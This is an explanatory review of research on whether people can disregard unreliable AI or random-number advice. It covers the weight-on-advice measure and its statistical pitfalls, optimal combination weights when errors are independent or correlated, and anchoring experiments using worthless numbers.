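# Anchoring on low-quality AI advice: can people disregard machine suggestions they know to be unreliable?

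## What anchoring on AI advice means and how it is measured

A person looks at a jar of coins and estimates that it holds 40. An AI system estimates 60. The person reconsiders and answers 46, which is 6 more than their first estimate and 14 less than the AI's.

People make such adjustments when they consult a forecast, a risk score or a chatbot. Adjusting often helps, because combining two independent estimates usually gives a smaller error than relying on one. It becomes a problem when the AI is poor at the task, and is more puzzling when the person knows this and adjusts anyway. Psychologists began studying how numbers and other people's advice influence judgements decades before people asked chatbots for estimates, and most of the vocabulary for AI advice comes from that work.

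An anchor is a value that a person sees before making a judgement and that may pull the judgement towards it. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a questioner asks half of an audience whether Elvis was older or younger than 45 when he died, asks the other half the same about 75, and then asks everyone for his age at death. The first half tends to give lower answers. Because the questioner might have picked 45 for a reason, Tversky and Kahneman took their number from a wheel of fortune in the best-known experiment of this kind.

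Anchoring is a shift of a judgement towards an anchor beyond what the anchor's information justifies, so whether a shift counts as anchoring depends on how reliable the anchor is. The person who moved six coins and stopped at 46 moved too little if the AI has a record of missing by no more than two coins, but should not have moved at all if it picks numbers at random. Collins uses this point to criticise an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, who told workers that an AI was 85% accurate at predicting whether students would pass a class, when its accuracy on the main task was around 60%. On the cases the AI got wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who had none, which Rastogi and colleagues read as anchoring bias. Collins replies that the workers had good reason to believe the 85%, since their practice trials had borne it out, and that they did markedly better than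 the unaided workers on the cases the AI got right. He is right that a shift towards a mistaken answer does not by itself show anchoring. But his objection does not apply to experiments in which people know that the number is worthless, because no information then justifies any shift.

Writers on advice also use "anchoring" for the opposite pull, where people stay too close to their own first estimate and so move too little towards good advice. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, list this among the explanations for why people underuse advice. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, notes that studies able to compare the explanations have mostly favoured ones other than anchoring.

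### The judge-adviser design

Most of the measurements come from judge-adviser experiments, a design that Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. A participant (the "judge") gives a first estimate, sees advice, and then gives a final estimate. The judge rarely meets the adviser, and Treffenstädt observes that in many of these experiments the advice is only computer-generated numbers or earlier participants' answers. Replacing the adviser with an AI in these experiments therefore changes little except the label.

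The usual measure is the weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

For the jar of coins, this gives (46 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 6/20 = 0.3. The weight is 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it. The final estimate here is a weighted average of the person's first estimate and the advice: 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46.

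The weight measures how far someone moved, but not why. The person may have thought the machine might know something, chosen to go up by four coins, and drifted up another two without meaning to. The first four coins are the intended use of the advice, and the other two are residual pull, the part of a shift that remains when the person means to give the advice no weight. The 0.3 includes both, so a researcher who wants to separate them has to ask people what they intended, or give them advice they have no reason to use.

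### Where the formula fails

When the first estimate and the advice are the same, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Pálfi and colleagues had to exclude 215 of 3,140 responses (7%) for this reason. In their study, 157 British general practitioners read about hypothetical patients, estimated each one's risk of bowel cancer, saw the estimate of a validated risk calculator, and could then revise their own. Advice can still influence people in such cases. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found across six experiments that advice close to the first estimate often left the estimate unchanged but made people more confident in it, so advice with a weight of zero may still have had an effect.

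The weight can also mislead when the advice is very close to the first estimate. Someone who starts at 58 coins, sees advice of 60 and ends at 61 gets a weight of 1.5; if they had ended at 57, the weight would be −0.5. These weights suggest strong reactions, but the estimates moved by only a few coins. Researchers commonly replace values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0, as Pálfi and colleagues did for 3% of their responses. Some also discard trials in which the advice was very close to the first estimate.

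Clipping can make useless advice appear to influence people when it doesn't. Suppose two people ignore a random number but change their estimates slightly, one with a weight of 0.2 and the other with a weight of −0.2. Their average weight is 0, but clipping the negative weight to 0 raises the average to 0.1. This distortion is small with ordinary advice, since few people move away from it, but it could change the result of a study testing whether a small pull differs from zero.

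An average can also mislead by hiding how much responses differ. The doctors in the cancer experiment had a mean weight of 0.54, but only 12% of responses fell near the middle. They left their estimate unchanged in 29% of responses and adopted the algorithm's figure outright in 27%. Similarly, a mean of 0.3 might describe a group in which everyone moves a little toward the advice, like the person with the jar, or one in which three out of ten people adopt the advice completely and the rest ignore it.

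The weight also changes with the distance between the advice and the person's first estimate. Schultze and colleagues found lower weights when the advice was very near or far from that estimate than when it was in between. Advice from an AI that is far off may therefore get a lower weight than advice that is slightly off, yet still move people's estimates further in absolute terms.

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose replacing the ratio with regression. The researcher fits one statistical model to all the final estimates, with the first estimates and the advice as inputs, to estimate how strongly each contributed, so no trial needs its own denominator. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a fitted weight of 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert, but the ratio, with small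 gaps left out and values clipped, is 0.41 for the AI and 0.44 for the expert. A difference of a tenth between two papers may therefore come only from how they calculated the weight. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, regression works poorly when judge and adviser are not independent, for example because both have looked at the same information.

### Yes-or-no tasks

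Many AI systems give a label instead of a number, such as marking a scan as suspicious or an applicant as likely to default, so researchers cannot measure how far people move toward the advice. They can instead count how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction. Others count how many final decisions match the advice, but this also includes people who agreed with it from the start. Treffenstädt adds that such shares are coarse unless each participant makes many decisions.

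Counting how often people switch answers misses changes in confidence that don't change the answer. A doctor who is 90% sure that a scan is clean, then drops to 55% after the AI flags it, is counted as uninfluenced. Counting switches can also mistake deference for anchoring. Collins points out that someone who ends up agreeing with the AI may have adjusted too little from its answer or may simply have deferred to it, and the data look the same in both cases. Yes-or-no experiments are better at showing overreliance (going along with the AI when it is wrong) and underreliance (rejecting it when it is right) than at showing anchoring in the strict sense.

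### What makes advice poor, and what it takes to know it

"Bad" AI advice can mean advice that is useless, inferior or wrong. Useless advice carries no information about the answer, like a random number given as the count of coins in a jar. Inferior advice is less accurate on average than the person's own estimate but still carries some information. For example, an AI that is typically off by 20 coins, when the person is off by 10, will still tend to give higher estimates for fuller jars. Wrong advice is incorrect in a particular case, and even an excellent system sometimes gives it.

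The right response depends on the kind of bad advice. Useless advice deserves no weight, but inferior advice may deserve a little, and ignoring it can make a person less accurate. No fixed weight helps with wrong advice, because the person would have to recognise the particular cases in which it is wrong. There are therefore three separate questions: whether the advice was bad, whether the person recognised that it was, and whether partly following it was a mistake.

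Recognition needs the same care, because telling people how often the AI is right or how close it comes (its stated accuracy) does not guarantee that they take it in. Pálfi and colleagues told half of the doctors in their study how the cancer algorithm was developed and that it distinguished patients with cancer from those without it about 90% of the time. The data did not show that these doctors revised their estimates more than the others did.

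People can also learn how accurate an AI is by seeing its results. This experienced accuracy can have a large effect on how much weight they give its advice. Pálfi and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which participants had either a good or a poor adviser and had to work out which from feedback. They gave the good adviser's advice a mean weight of 0.52 and the poor adviser's 0.26. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) concludes from three experiments with multi-turn conversations that people can adapt to an assistant's reliability only when they learn the true answers.

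Finally, researchers can ask people how good they think the advice is. In *The weight of advice in older age*, Bailey, Ebner and colleagues asked people to rate advice from an expert and a novice, and separately measured how much they used it. A low rating is the most direct evidence that someone recognised poor advice, because researchers do not have to assume that the person believed a warning or kept count of errors. In most experiments, however, researchers provide a warning or a record of errors and infer that people recognised the advice was poor.

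Ratings measure trust, which is what people believe or feel about a source. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is, in general or in the case at hand. The weight on advice and the switch fraction measure reliance, which is what people do with the advice. People's trust in a source can differ from their reliance on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided on a donation after a chat with a language model, after a chat with another person, or with no advice. They preferred the model's advice, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Someone who saw only the questionnaire results would have had reason to think that the model had more influence. With poor advice, the concern is instead that people may rate the source low and still use its advice.

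Automation bias, which is closely related to anchoring, means accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Someone who writes down the AI's 60 without looking at the jar shows automation bias. The person who looked, made an estimate and ended at 46 had done some checking, but the AI's number still influenced the answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* follows earlier work in treating anchoring as a facet of automation bias, because in both cases people fail to move away from faulty output. The distinction still matters in practice. Making people estimate before they see the AI's answer should help those who would otherwise copy it, but it did not protect the person who estimated first from anchoring.

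### Typical weights

People usually give another person's advice a weight of 0.30 to 0.35, according to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). The paper tested whether the label "algorithm" changes that weight. Within each experiment, all participants saw the same advice, an average of many earlier participants' estimates. Some read that it came from people and others that it came from an algorithm.

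| Task in the experiments of Logg and colleagues | Advice labelled human | Advice labelled algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person in a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart position of songs | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction between strangers | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The photograph again, with new participants | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight each time, by 0.12 to 0.16. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the results of the attraction task, and on average they expected the opposite. None of these results show anchoring. In the photograph task, the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164, so participants who moved less than halfway from their first estimate to the advice would have been more accurate if they had adopted it fully.

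People often, but not always, give algorithmic advice more weight than human advice. Pálfi and colleagues cite studies in which people gave algorithms a weight of only 0.25 or 0.28, and Rebholz (2023) found that laypeople gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice, while experts weighted the two equally. The doctors' weight of 0.54 is among the highest on record, and the tool was good enough to justify it.

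The most informative baseline for advice of doubtful quality is a meta-analysis of 53 articles with 17,296 participants, which found a mean weight on advice of 0.39. The mean was 0.48 when experimenters presented the adviser as good, 0.37 when they described the adviser neutrally, and still 0.32 when they presented the adviser as poor, for instance as a novice. Part of that 0.32 may be sensible, because a novice usually knows something.

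## How much weight inaccurate advice deserves

Advice that is less accurate than a person's own estimate can still improve that estimate, so whether a mean weight of 0.32 is too high for poor advisers depends on how inaccurate they are.

Suppose a jar holds 50 coins and a person estimates 40. An AI's estimate is off by 20, twice the person's error, and is equally likely to be 70 or 30. If the person gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.2, an estimate of 70 moves them up to 46, and they miss by 4 instead of 10. An estimate of 30 moves them down to 38, and they miss by 12. The advice reduces their error by 6 coins half the time and increases it by 2 the other half. It helps when the truth lies between the two estimates. *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds*, a review of research on collective judgement, says the basic reason for combining judgements is that independent errors are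 more likely to fall on both sides of the truth.

### The benchmark weight

Let s be the standard deviation of the person's errors and a that of the AI's, which is roughly how far each typically misses. Assume that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that the direction and size of one's error reveal nothing about the other's. If the person gives the advice a weight of w, their final error is (1 − w) times their own error plus w times the AI's. Squaring this and averaging over many jars gives

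mean squared error = (1 − w)²s² + w²a²

because the product of two independent errors averages to zero. The error is smallest where the slope of this expression is zero, that is, where wa² = (1 − w)s². Solving for w gives the benchmark weight:

benchmark weight = s² / (s² + a²)

The idea comes from economic forecasting. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of that field, traces it to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 looked for the weights that minimise the error of two combined forecasts. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, apply the same reasoning to the judge-adviser design. They point out that the formula never gives either person a weight of exactly zero if both make some errors and neither's errors are infinitely large.

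With s = 10 and a = 20, the benchmark weight is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2. At that weight, the mean squared error falls from 100 to 64 + 16 = 80, and the typical error (its square root) falls from 10 coins to about 8.9. A person who gives the advice a weight of 0.3 still does better than one who ignores it, with a typical error of about 9.2. At 0.4, the typical error is back to 10. Averaging the two estimates equally raises it to about 11.2, and adopting the AI's figure raises it to 20.

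On average, advice does no harm until its weight exceeds twice the benchmark. Subtracting s², the error from ignoring the advice, from the mean squared error leaves w × [w(s² + a²) − 2s²], which is negative for every positive w below 2s² / (s² + a²). A weight of 0.32 is ideal when the adviser's typical error is about 1.5 times the judge's, and it does no harm until the adviser's error is about 2.3 times the judge's. Many novices are probably more accurate than that, so the 0.32 alone does not show that people overuse poor advice.

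The formula uses squared errors and treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad. A doctor who would rather order an unnecessary test than miss a cancer may sensibly move further towards a high risk score than towards a low one. The pattern of the AI's errors also matters. If the AI is always exactly 20 coins too high, a person who knows this can subtract 20 and get the exact answer, even though the AI's typical error is the same 20 as before.

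### Averaging, choosing and misjudging the AI

People rarely know s and a, so they may need a rule that requires less information. Soll and Larrick (2009) compared two such rules, averaging the estimates equally and choosing whichever seems more accurate. As Bednarik and Schultze summarise their model, averaging usually works better. Choosing works better when one person is much more accurate and it is easy to tell which, and its advantage grows if both tend to err in the same direction. In Soll and Larrick's experiments, people chose one of the estimates in close to half of cases and averaged in about a fifth.

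An AI can easily be so inaccurate that averaging its estimate with the judge's increases the judge's error. Bednarik and Schultze define m as the ratio of the adviser's squared error to the judge's, and show that averaging leaves the judge with (1 + m)/4 of their original squared error. Averaging therefore increases the error when m is above 3, which for the person with the jar means an AI that typically misses by more than about 17 coins. The AI in the example has an m of 4.

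Bednarik and Schultze also ask what happens when the judge weights the advice by a mistaken view of m. Weighting tolerates such mistakes well. When the judge's error is 50% larger than the adviser's, weighting still beats averaging even if the judge over- or underestimates the difference in ability by 50%. In the jar example, where the AI typically misses by 20 coins, the weight that seemed right to a person would do harm only if they believed the AI typically missed by less than about 12. Someone who thinks the AI is less accurate than it is benefits less from its advice but isn't harmed by it.

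Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, notes that simple averages of forecasts have often outperformed combinations that use estimated weights, and that the usual explanation is error in estimating the weights. Bednarik and Schultze reply that someone with a single adviser has only one quantity to estimate, so such errors have less chance to build up.

This assumes that people give the advice a steady weight. Suppose instead that a person adopts the AI's estimate for three jars in ten, picked without regard to which estimate is better, and ignores it for the other seven. Their mean weight is 0.3, the same as if they always moved three tenths of the way toward the AI's estimate, but their mean squared error is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 400 = 190, which gives a typical error of about 13.8 coins instead of 9.2. A mean weight below the break-even point is therefore reassuring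 only if the individual weights don't vary much.

### An experiment with good and poor machine advice

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to compare people with the benchmark. Its 89 participants estimated the proportions of blue and orange pixels in a rectangle, saw a machine's recommendation and answered again. They then saw the true proportions. The recommendations were accurate at first, became worse than the participants' own estimates for 20 trials, and then recovered.

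The last column below is a rough calculation that treats the average misses as standard deviations. The recommendations were random draws around the truth, so their errors were independent of the participants' errors.

| Phase | First estimate misses by | Advice misses by | Final estimate misses by | Weight given | Benchmark weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 | about 0.94 |
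| Poor advice | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 | about 0.25 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 | about 0.93 |

During the poor phase, participants weighted the machine's advice slightly above the benchmark but well below the break-even weight of about 0.5, and their final estimates were a little better than their first ones. A steady weight of 0.32 should have reduced the average error to about 2.5, so they probably lost some of the benefit by varying the weight. Their larger mistake was giving the good advice far too little weight.

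Participants gave more weight to more accurate advice, but their weights varied much less than the benchmark did. If people generally respond this weakly to accuracy, they will underuse excellent advice, overuse very poor advice, and give about the right weight to advice in between. The participants also learned the true answer after every trial, an advantage most users of AI lack.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

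Two estimates of a jar's contents often go wrong for the same reason, such as a thick glass bottom that makes the jar look fuller than it is. *Combining Forecasts* (2020) reports that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, and often highly so. An AI that learned from human answers may make the same mistakes as the people it advises.

Let r be the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. The mean squared error gains an extra term, 2w(1 − w)rsa, and the benchmark becomes

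benchmark weight = (s² − rsa) / (s² + a² − 2rsa)

Physicists use this formula to combine two measurements of the same quantity, as Lista (2016) explains in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*. With s = 10, a = 20 and r = 0.5, the numerator is 100 − 100 = 0, so the person should ignore the AI even though its estimates carry information. In the example of the 50-coin jar, this correlation means the AI errs on the same side as the person three times out of four. The person's error then grows by 2 coins three times for every time it shrinks by 6, and they end up worse off because squaring gives more weight to large misses.

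| Weight on advice | Typical error, r = 0 | Typical error, r = 0.25 | Typical error, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| 0.2 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| 0.3 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| 0.4 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 13.2 |

A correlation of even 0.25 between the errors lowers the benchmark to 0.125 and the break-even weight to 0.25, so a weight of 0.3, which helped when the errors were independent, now does harm. Defending a given weight by pointing only to the AI's accuracy is therefore risky.

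In this example, the benchmark turns negative when r is above 0.5, meaning the person should move away from the advice. The AI then tends to make larger errors in the same direction as the person's, so an AI estimate above theirs suggests that both are too high. Lista warns that results in this range depend heavily on the exact correlation, and few users could know it well enough to try adjusting this way.

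### Why useless advice deserves no weight

The first formula does not apply to random numbers, because it assumes that the advice varies around the true count. A number picked at random between 0 and 100 varies around 50 whether the jar holds 20 coins or 80. Treating it as very inaccurate advice and applying the formula anyway would give a benchmark of about 0.1 for a jar of 50 coins, since the number typically misses that count by about 29.

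Suppose the person's estimate of 40 already takes into account everything they know, including how full such jars usually are. The gap between 40 and the random number is then no evidence of whether 40 is too high or too low, and moving towards the number only adds noise. A weight of 0.2, which was ideal for the inferior AI, raises the typical error from 10 coins to about 11.7, and any other weight above zero also makes the estimate worse. A person who suspects their guesses are too extreme might do well to move towards a typical count, but they can do that without a random number.

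### Judging advice by how it turned out

Researchers who know the true answers can pick out the cases in which the AI was badly wrong and check whether people moved towards its advice. People usually did, and their answers in those cases usually became less accurate, but the same would happen to someone who used the advice perfectly.

If both sets of errors follow a normal distribution, the person who gives the inferior AI a weight of exactly 0.2 ends up with a final estimate worse than their first for about 42% of jars. If the AI were twice as accurate as the person instead of half as accurate, and they gave it the ideal weight of 0.8, their final estimate would still be worse for a quarter of the jars. A researcher who looked only at the jars where the estimate got worse would conclude that using the advice always did harm.

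Selecting cases by the AI's error creates the same problem. The inferior AI misses by more than 30 coins on about 13% of jars, and for those jars a weight of 0.2 does more harm than good on average. A person who could recognise those jars should ignore the AI, and a designer who could recognise them might withhold the advice. But someone who sees only the number 75 can't tell whether this is one of the bad cases, so they can only choose a weight that works over all the jars.

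Participants in Love and colleagues' experiment were in almost exactly this position on the first trial of the poor phase. Until then, the machine had missed by less than one percentage point on average, and nobody had seen it fail. Participants gave its recommendation a mean weight of 0.50, down from 0.59 on the trial before. That was too much for the advice they were now getting but reasonable given the machine's record, although a recommendation unusually far from their own estimate hinted that something had changed.

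It is fair to blame people for following wrong advice when there was a visible sign that it was wrong, such as an estimate of 4,000 coins for a jar that fits in one hand. Without such a sign, people who become more sceptical follow less of the right advice as well as less of the wrong. Collins finds this pattern in the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, which varied how long workers had to decide and whether they saw the AI's confidence. Whenever workers followed fewer of the AI's wrong predictions, they also followed fewer of its right ones, and their overall accuracy hardly changed.

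### The objection that following the AI is reasonable

Collins concludes more generally that much of what researchers call anchoring on AI is sensible use of information. He argues that to call a response biased, a researcher needs a model of how people should respond given what the experimenters have told them. On this view, people should start with a belief about the AI's accuracy and revise it as they see the AI succeed or fail, and a few failures need not outweigh a credible claim that it is usually right.

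Even weak AI advice can justify changing an answer. Suppose a worker is 55% sure that a student will pass, and an AI that is right 60% of the time predicts a fail. If the AI's mistakes are independent of the worker's and equally likely whether the student passes or fails, the chance of a pass drops to about 45%, so the worker should switch. Rastogi and colleagues told their workers that the AI was right 85% of the time. A worker who believes this should switch when the AI disagrees, unless they are more than 85% sure of their own answer.

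The same goes for numerical estimates. If an experimenter tells the person with the jar that the AI typically misses by 10 coins when it actually misses by 20, the person should average the two estimates. Doing so raises their typical error to 11.2, but they made no mistake given what they were told.

Collins adds that people more often rely on AI too little. He reanalysed data from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in which some participants chose to use a statistical model's forecasts and could change ten of them. Their changes made the forecasts less accurate. He also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This evidence cannot rule out overuse of poor AI, since the same people may underuse good advice and overuse bad advice. Love and colleagues' participants both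 underused and overused advice within half an hour.

The objection does not apply to useless advice, such as the randomly generated numbers that Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) used. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on how people weigh advice, notes that any weight given to those numbers was too much.

With inferior advice, researchers have to show that the weight participants gave it exceeds the benchmark. This requires data on how large the participants' and the AI's errors are and how closely those errors correlate, which most experiments don't fully provide. *Context of advice* criticizes many experiments for neither calculating the right weight nor reporting enough for readers to calculate it. The benchmark must also reflect what participants had been told or could have learned. Otherwise, researchers will fault them for not knowing what the experimenter withheld.

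A weight above that benchmark would show overuse, but the cause could still be that participants overrate the AI. Asking them how far off they think the AI's estimates and their own typically are would help to separate the two. Someone who says 20 coins for the AI and 10 for themselves, and has no reason to think the errors are related, should by their own account give the advice a weight of 0.2. If they consistently give it 0.4, their opinion of the AI cannot explain the difference.

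## Experiments with numbers and advice known to be useless

Researchers can test for overuse without calculating a benchmark by using numbers that carry no information. Tversky and Kahneman did this in 1974 with a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100, which, as Collins recounts, they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They spun the wheel, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

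Nobody estimated the percentage before the wheel stopped, so the usual formula for the weight on advice has no first estimate to work with. Comparing the two groups provides a substitute. Suppose each answer is a weighted average of what the person would have said anyway and the number on the wheel. What people would have said anyway should be about the same in both groups, so the difference between their answers is the weight times the difference between the two numbers:

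weight = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 ≈ 0.36

Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed this ratio in 1995 as a measure of anchoring. By this measure, people gave the wheel's number about as much weight as they usually give another person's advice.

People in anchoring experiments might take the number seriously only because the experimenters ask them to compare it with the answer. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested this with 116 students, who drew a slip from a bag that supposedly held many different numbers. Every numbered slip had 1,930 on it. Some students judged whether the United Nations had more or fewer countries than that. Others compared 1,930 with the number of physicians in the local phone book, which gave them no reason to connect it with the United Nations. All of them then estimated the number of member countries, which was about 185 at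 the time. Students who had drawn the number gave higher estimates than those whose slip let them skip the round, though the statistical evidence was modest (t = 2.16). From five studies, Wilson and colleagues concluded that an irrelevant number can influence an estimate if people pay enough attention to it, and that people who know more about the subject are less susceptible.

### Warnings and rewards

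If people drift towards a number without meaning to, warning them may not stop it. Wilson and colleagues found that people had difficulty avoiding the influence even when forewarned. In their account, a person can remove an unwanted influence from a judgement only if they notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their answer to adjust it. A warning can help people notice the influence and want to correct it, but they still won't know its size. Someone who sees a random 60 and then estimates that a jar holds 46 coins can't tell whether they would otherwise have said 40 or 45.

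Tversky and Kahneman reported that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the wheel of fortune. Epley and Gilovich, in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), argued that effort helps only with anchors people think of themselves. For example, a person asked how long an animal is pregnant may think of nine months, know that this is the human figure, and adjust from there. In their experiments, warnings and payments reduced the effect of these anchors but not of numbers supplied by the experimenter. An AI's estimate is a supplied number, so on this view trying harder would not reduce its effect.

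Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, offered a different reason for the failure of rewards. People who see a supplied number are usually unsure which way to adjust from it, and often think they have already adjusted too far. Suppose a group sees a random 60 before looking at the jar and gives an average estimate of 50. A prize for accuracy makes them all think harder. Some decide they are still too close to 60 and go lower, while others decide they went too far and go back up. The average stays near 50, so a researcher who compares averages will conclude that the prize did nothing. In their experiments, rewards did move estimates further from the anchor when people were certain which way to adjust, whether the anchor was supplied or self-generated.

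People who are warned that an AI counts coins too high know which way to correct, while people who are warned only that it is useless at counting coins do not. However, the more specific warning also makes the AI's estimate informative again.

Later research has not settled how much warnings help. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, repeated Epley and Gilovich's work in three studies totalling 657 participants. They found robust anchoring, but no evidence that a warning reduced it for either kind of anchor or that cognitive load (keeping people's minds busy with another task) increased it. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants in which cognitive load did increase anchoring and debiasing reduced it. Payment had little or no effect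 and information about direction had little effect, but this leaves open whether the two work in combination, as Simmons and colleagues claim.

The difference in sample size may explain some of this disagreement. Testing whether a warning halves an effect takes about sixteen times as many people as testing whether the effect exists, because the difference is half as large and comparing two differences doubles the statistical noise. A study of a few hundred people is enough to confirm anchoring but could easily miss the benefit of a useful warning. "Debiasing" also includes more than warnings. Having people list reasons why the number might be wrong gives them more help than only telling them that numbers can mislead.

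### How a worthless number could influence an estimate

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for anchoring, and they disagree about what should happen once people learn that the number is worthless.

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. A person who sees 60 starts there, decides that the jar looks emptier than that, and works downwards. They reject 55 as too high but stop at 50 because it seems possible, even though 40 would have seemed more likely had they gone on. Someone who starts from 20 works upwards and stops too low for the same reason. Learning that the number is worthless helps if it makes the person start somewhere else, but not if they still start at 60 because it is on their mind. In a judge-adviser experiment, though, a person who has already written down 40 has their own starting point, so this explanation predicts that useless advice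 will have little effect.

Other researchers, including Chapman and Johnson, have argued that an anchor changes which facts come to mind. To judge whether the jar might hold 60 coins, a person looks for signs that it does, and notices that the coins are small and reach almost to the lid. They pay less attention to signs of a lower count, such as the thick glass bottom, so the evidence they use for their estimate favours a high number. On this account, people avoid the anchor's influence only if they never consider the number as a possible answer. Once they have considered it, being told that it is worthless doesn't help, because they can reject the 60 but have no reason to reject what they noticed about the coins, which is true.

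Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor distorts the response scale without changing a person's impression of the object. After seeing 60, a person may feel that 40 sounds like very few coins, so they write 46 even though the jar looks as full as before. Knowing that the 60 came from a random number generator does not change how 40 sounds beside it. The distinctive prediction of this explanation is that the anchor's effect should disappear when people answer in another form, such as by saying which of two jars holds more.

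The simplest explanation is that people assume nobody would show them a number without a reason. If so, the number should stop influencing them once they fully believe it is worthless, and any remaining influence would come from doubt. Wilson and colleagues reply that this cannot be the whole explanation, since people shift towards plainly uninformative numbers even when their answers are anonymous. But participants may not find a number as uninformative as the experimenter intends. Tversky and Kahneman chose where the wheel would stop, and Wilson and colleagues chose the number in the bag, so participants who suspected that the number had been chosen deliberately were right.

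People may also give poor advice a token weight out of politeness when it comes from a person. Treffenstädt describes a suggestion by Harvey and Fischer that people do this to avoid offending the adviser, who might otherwise refuse to help again. Such people would be using the advice intentionally, and they would have no such reason to use a number from a random number generator.

The evidence does not single out one explanation. The patterns in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* fit insufficient adjustment and accounts based on noise in people's judgements better than selective recall. The same experiment found weaker anchoring when the number was less informative about the answer. The inference explanation predicts this directly, but so would any explanation in which people deliberately use a number they consider informative, as well as being influenced by it involuntarily.

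### Replications and random numbers

Anchoring has replicated better than many findings in psychology, but some of the successful replications used informative numbers. In the 2014 Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues repeated 13 effects with thousands of participants and found strong anchoring effects. However, the anchors gave participants true information, for example that Chicago has more than 200,000 inhabitants. This gave them some reason to treat 200,000 as a hint about the city's size, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond to a number they know is random.

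The broadest evidence comes from *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results. On average, people who saw a high anchor gave answers 0.825 standard deviations higher than people who saw a low one. If answers follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person from the high group gives a higher answer than a randomly chosen person from the low group about 72% of the time. The effect stayed large after corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

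Yet nearly all the variation among the results reflects real differences between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular kind of anchor. The meta-analysis finds "reduced (or null) effects" for random numbers, for numbers that people merely happen to see, and for anchors on a different dimension from the answer, such as a street number before a question about physicians. This counts against the broader conclusion of Wilson and colleagues that an unrelated number on someone's mind is enough to influence their answer. It also makes the wheel experiment a poor basis for estimating how strongly random numbers usually influence answers.

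In the meta-analysis, studies that paid their participants also found weaker anchoring, but the large experiment did not confirm this effect. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version that reports both results, notes the disagreement. The experiment is better evidence about payment because it assigned payment at random, while the studies that paid may have differed from the others in many ways.

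Experiments on prices suggest that anchoring depends on how visibly random the number is. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would pay the last two digits of their social security number in dollars for various products, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) rolled two dice in front of their participants and found no effect. There was also no effect when 316 people rolled a ten-sided die themselves to set a price for a bottle of wine. These experiments also differed in whether people were buying or selling, so the dice may not explain the different results. Questions about price also have no correct answer, unlike questions about how many coins are in a jar. Still, the experiments show that people can sometimes see a random number, and even consider it as an answer,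 without measurably changing their own answer.

### Advice introduced as useless

A number from a wheel does not come from an adviser, so to test whether people can ignore advice they know to be useless, researchers have to put a worthless number where the advice would normally be. Schultze's (2010) doctoral dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice"), did this in judge-adviser experiments. Some participants received advice from supposedly competent advisers and gave it a lot of weight. Others received what Schultze presented as computer-generated random numbers with no validity, and still did not disregard them completely.

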